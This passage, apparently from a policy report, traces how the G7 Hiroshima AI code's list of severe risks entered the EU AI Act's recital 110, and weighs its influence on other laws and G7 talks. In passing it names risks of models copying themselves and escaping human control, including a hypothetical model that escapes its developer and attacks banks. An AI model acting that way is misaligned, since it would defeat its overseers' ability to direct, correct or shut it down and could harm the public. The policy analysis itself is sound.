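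New models do not fully explain Japan's interest in safety. In December 2025, Takaichi asked for an AI summit that would cover risk among other subjects, and by February officials were discussing a stronger AISI. Japan therefore had some interest in safety before the alarm over Mythos, as would be expected if it were pursuing promotion and safety in parallel. Promotion may also have affected how Japan responded to the new models. The July plan relies on guidance, voluntary cooperation and better defences, which are the tools that a promotional law had left available.

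The summit could provide better evidence of Japan's stance on severe risks than another speech, because a host has more control over the agenda than a guest. The July plan lists the summit under cooperation with South-East Asia and other developing regions, directly after an item on helping Japanese AI companies sell there. Its stated aim is an international model of cooperation on trustworthy AI, which could mean shared tests for dangerous models or a trade event that ends with a declaration. The government has not announced a date.

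## Whether the voluntary code prepared or delayed binding rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which binds companies that offer AI in the European market, repeats almost word for word the Hiroshima code's list of severe risks, including models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could harm an entire city. But the EU had helped write the code, so the similarity does not show whether Japan's diplomacy prepared the law. While negotiators were finishing the act, three G7 governments tried to replace its rules for the most advanced models with voluntary codes.

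### The code's list in recital 110

The list is in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, where the legislators explain their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties themselves.

Recital 110 first lists harms that general-purpose models could cause, such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors (*Recital 110*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It then lists risks identified by unnamed "international approaches" (*Recital 110*, copy on a compliance website). The two entries that are easiest to trace come later in the list (*Recital 110*, European Commission).

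| Subject | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to "design acquisition, or use", including for non-state actors | The same barriers and the same missing comma; no non-state actors |
| Cyber capability | Finding flaws, exploiting them and using them; possible defensive value | The same three activities; nothing on defence |
| Physical systems | Capacity to control them and interfere with critical infrastructure | The same |
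| Self-replication | Models "making copies of themselves" or training other models | The same |
| Chain reactions | Up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | The same |
| Control in general | None | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The White House commitments of July 2023 also covered self-replication, so the code and the recital could both have taken that item from them. But the American text had nothing on chain reactions or on training other models. It also had a comma between "design" and "acquisition" that is missing from both the G7 code and the recital. Both also contain the phrase "an entire domain activity", which is not normal English. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have made both slips independently, so the recital is almost certainly based on the code or a draft of it.

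The Europeans left out the code's remark about defensive uses of hacking and added the general phrase about control, which matches a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the EU issued that declaration at the British AI summit on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders welcomed the code.

The dates fit this order. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. In December 2023, the Council of the EU still listed foundation models among the topics that governments and the European Parliament had to settle. A *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) dated 6 December defined systemic risk as a risk specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. According to Agence Europe, negotiators resolved the issue in the first 22 hours of talks that began that afternoon. A recital that combines the code with a declaration of 1 November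 must have been finalised after both were issued.

This documented borrowing supports what members of the European Parliament told Allen and Adamson, that the code had inspired parts of the act. It is much weaker evidence of Japanese influence on Brussels, because the Commission had worked on the code since May 2023 and may have reused its own sentences. Just after the list, the version of the code that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published mentions "systemic risks", a term the EU had already used in its 2022 law on online platforms. "Domain activity" looks like a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, which would come naturally to an official in Brussels or Paris, but one odd phrase is weak evidence.

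If the Commission did write the entry on chain reactions, it published the idea through the G7 and cited it a few weeks later as an international approach. The G7 would still have been useful, because legislators can more easily defend a sentence that seven governments have already accepted.

### From attention to legal duties

Under the code, developers should "devote attention" to the listed risks, and recital 110 uses similar wording. The act's articles are stricter. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and keep the model secure.

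The act also presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A less advanced model can still pose systemic risks through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These rules bind American companies that want to operate in the EU, according to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). That matters a good deal because those companies build the leading models.

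The act is also firmer on timing. According to *Recital 114*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, and document their adversarial testing. But the act is no stricter than the code on outside testers, since the recital calls for internal *or* independent external testing, "as appropriate", whereas the code called for both.

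The largest additions are powers to inspect models and enforce the rules. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The act relies on codes of practice for the details, and *Recital 116* says these should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. The first was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the act. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

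Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chapter describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is much wider than the Hiroshima entry on self-replication, and closer to the controllability that Japan proposed in 2016. The chapter still lists self-replication among the many capabilities a developer should consider when looking for risks.

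The chapter gives less weight to cascading effects. It treats them as a feature that can help make another risk systemic, not as one of the four risks developers must assess. A developer could therefore assess all four carefully without considering how many banks depend on its model.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* acknowledges drawing on international approaches. These could include Hiroshima, but the chapter's central mechanism looks much more like the Seoul commitments. A signatory defines levels of risk in advance, explains which ones it will accept, and proceeds only if the model stays within the accepted levels.

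In the earlier example, an imaginary company's model helped six of forty volunteers plan a dangerous procedure, even with safeguards. If the company had signed the European code, its managers would have set an acceptable level of risk before the trial and sent the AI Office a report justifying the release. They would also have known that the Commission could examine that report and act on it. The company would still have proposed the level itself, so it could have chosen a lenient one. But its managers could no longer have looked at the result first and then decided among themselves that it was reasonable.

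Binding law also covers companies that avoid voluntary schemes. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Neither has filed a Hiroshima report. The AI Act still applies to any sufficiently capable model that either company offers in Europe.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the same subject as the code in different language. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not list chain reactions or name the Hiroshima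 code.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how it takes international standards into account, so a company could mention the Hiroshima code there. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Both laws resemble the Seoul commitments and frontier developers' own earlier policies more closely than the Hiroshima code.

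The White House accord that AI companies signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not show that the Hiroshima code prepared binding rules. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. The Hiroshima code also encouraged internal governance structures and outside testing, but both are common in risk management, and the companies could have got the ideas elsewhere.

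People who study the same models tend to worry about the same dangers, so it is poor evidence of borrowing that two texts both cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. Matching details of wording or punctuation, such as the same missing comma, are good evidence. By that standard, the American texts developed in parallel with the code, and any influence it had on them was indirect.

### Governments that preferred codes to law

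In November 2023, within weeks of the code's publication, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. They pressed the Council presidency to replace the planned rules with codes of conduct for developers. In a joint paper, they suggested that these codes could follow the principles agreed in the Hiroshima process. But Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

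Three governments that had just approved guidance for use until laws were ready cited it as a reason to leave out part of a law, which is what critics of voluntary texts fear. The attempt failed, but it came at the most delicate stage of the negotiations, and Europe might have ended up without rules for frontier models if the balance among the member states had been slightly different.

The Hiroshima code's contribution is harder to gauge. France and Germany would probably have favoured self-regulation anyway, because they had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The code gave them a respectable text to cite, which helps somewhat in a negotiation, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to weaken the rules.

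Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. In 2024 Tech7, a group of industry associations from the G7 countries, asked governments to build on the success of the Hiroshima work and stressed regulatory cooperation that supports innovation. This is unsurprising, since companies usually prefer guidance to penalties. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that in September 2026 G20 innovation ministers, including Japan's industry minister Ryosei Akazawa, called on countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder innovation. Their appeal shows that light rules were popular, but it doesn't establish that the Hiroshima work was the reason.

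Canada's AI bill was before parliament when the G7 adopted the code, and it died when the government prorogued parliament in January 2025. Its failure could likewise be mistaken for evidence that the code delayed binding rules.

It is harder to judge whether the code delayed binding rules in Japan. In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a concept for a law on advanced foundation models with significant social impact, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa list among the new efforts to regulate such models. The government then passed a promotion law without penalties, and a working group did not present a draft with duties and penalties until November 2026. In the meantime, officials could point to the Hiroshima code as their answer to frontier risk. They also had other reasons to wait, including Japan's low use of AI and its long habit of steering companies through guidance.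 Showing that the code caused the delay would require a minister's statement or an internal paper citing it as a reason to drop the stricter law.

The code's defenders reply that it displaced nothing because no binding G7 text was on offer. The G7 cannot legislate, but a voluntary G7 text can still weaken the case for national and European laws, which were the ones at risk. A better defence is what happened in Brussels, where three governments proposed a code in place of binding rules, legislators resisted, and the final law included the G7 code's list of risks.

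### The G7 meeting of 20 October 2026

Voluntary texts can also hinder stronger institutions. On 22 September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his international counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers discussed something smaller than such an organisation when they met online four weeks later.

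France, as host, issued a chair's statement on frontier AI, which 春夏冬 summarised from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement lists loss of control, malicious cyber activity and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The G7 ministers' declaration of 29 May had already listed the last two. Unlike the Hiroshima code, neither list includes nuclear weapons.

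The ministers based their talks on the Hiroshima process and the May declaration. They saw a need to coordinate efforts to understand frontier risks and incidents and share information about them. They also saw value in drawing on existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's working party on AI governance, standards bodies and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

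The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, but did not choose any for developers to adopt. They also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, especially if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several fields at once. The group was one of several options, and they did not decide to create it.

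Such a group is needed because the G7 has four channels that each deal with only part of the problem: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and a diplomatic group on cyber policy. If a model escaped its developer's control and attacked banks in several countries, officials in all four might start separate discussions before anyone knew who was responsible for the overall response.

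Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's communications minister, described the Hiroshima process as a common foundation for AI governance that must respond quickly to new risks. He offered three contributions:

- cooperation on safety with the other G7 countries and the OECD, such as risk assessment and information sharing;
- use of the Friends Group to spread the G7's values;
- joint work on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with like-minded countries and the Global South.

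The first of these directly concerns frontier risk. The second and third have more to do with diplomacy and trade, although they could improve safety if the partner countries also learned to test models.

According to 春夏冬, Japan gains from the decision to build on existing work because it can bring its own framework to the present arrangement, whereas a new organisation would start a contest over its design and leadership. But the present arrangement may not suit the problem of catastrophic risk. The reporting framework began as a questionnaire with no question about weapons or self-replication, and companies fill it in only about once a year, so governments that want to hear of a dangerous incident within hours need something else. The statement places the framework alongside bodies with more technical skill, so the G7 has not made it the only tool.

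No evidence connects the Hiroshima framework to what happened to Solomon's organisation. Seven governments that agree on little may choose existing bodies simply because negotiating a new one takes years.

### What seventy supporters show

The Friends Group began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. It had 66 by March 2026, and 69 countries and the EU by August. The Partners' Community, its counterpart for companies and organisations, grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October.

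Members "support the spirit" of the Hiroshima process, in the words of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Their support is a diplomatic achievement for Japan, since most of these governments had no part in writing the texts. But the code's actions, such as testing models and protecting their weights, are for organisations that develop advanced AI, and only a few members are home to a frontier developer. A government that joins does not have to pass a law, spend money or persuade any company to report.

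A country with no AI developers can endorse the code, so endorsement by countries does not show whether developers comply with it. Assessing compliance requires looking at the developers themselves, and the October batch of reports covered only 31 organisations of all kinds. 春夏冬 makes a similar point, that a larger Friends Group does not by itself produce more reporting.

The group's members could still influence developers as customers. If seventy governments refused to buy AI from any company that had not published the results of its tests for weapons and cyber capabilities, developers would have a reason to publish them. But the members might then have to turn down the best model available.

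### The same rules without Hiroshima

Even if the G7 had never started the Hiroshima process, Europe would probably have adopted much the same articles on evaluation, incidents and security, because its legislators had their own reasons to regulate frontier models. The European Parliament adopted a position with rules for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the Hiroshima code, and defended those rules against three governments that preferred codes of conduct.

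The recital could have taken weapons, hacking and self-replication from the White House commitments and the phrase about control from Bletchley, but neither source had the entry on chain reactions. Without Hiroshima, the recital would have included that entry only if the Commission had already drafted it or someone else had thought of it within a few months. A European draft from before October 2023 with the same sentence would show that the EU did not need the G7 for this entry. A negotiator's note tracing one of the act's duties to the code would be much stronger evidence of Japan's influence than the copied list.

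The Code of Practice and the American state laws did not need the Hiroshima code if the Seoul commitments and the developers' own safety policies would have appeared on schedule without it. They probably would have, because Anthropic's first policy and Britain's plans for the summit that led to Seoul both came before the Hiroshima code. But British and American officials also took part in the G7 talks and may have carried ideas from one negotiation to the other.

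Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe that the code builds on policies G7 members already had. This helps explain why governments could accept it quickly and why its wording fitted into a European law. It also makes the code's own effect hard to isolate, since those policies could have influenced later rules directly.

The October 2026 meeting is the hardest part to imagine without Hiroshima, though the ministers might well have met anyway, since France had its own interest in frontier risk and the Paris Call followed within three weeks. They would have needed another starting point, perhaps the network of bodies that test advanced models, and might then have talked more about testing and less about reports.
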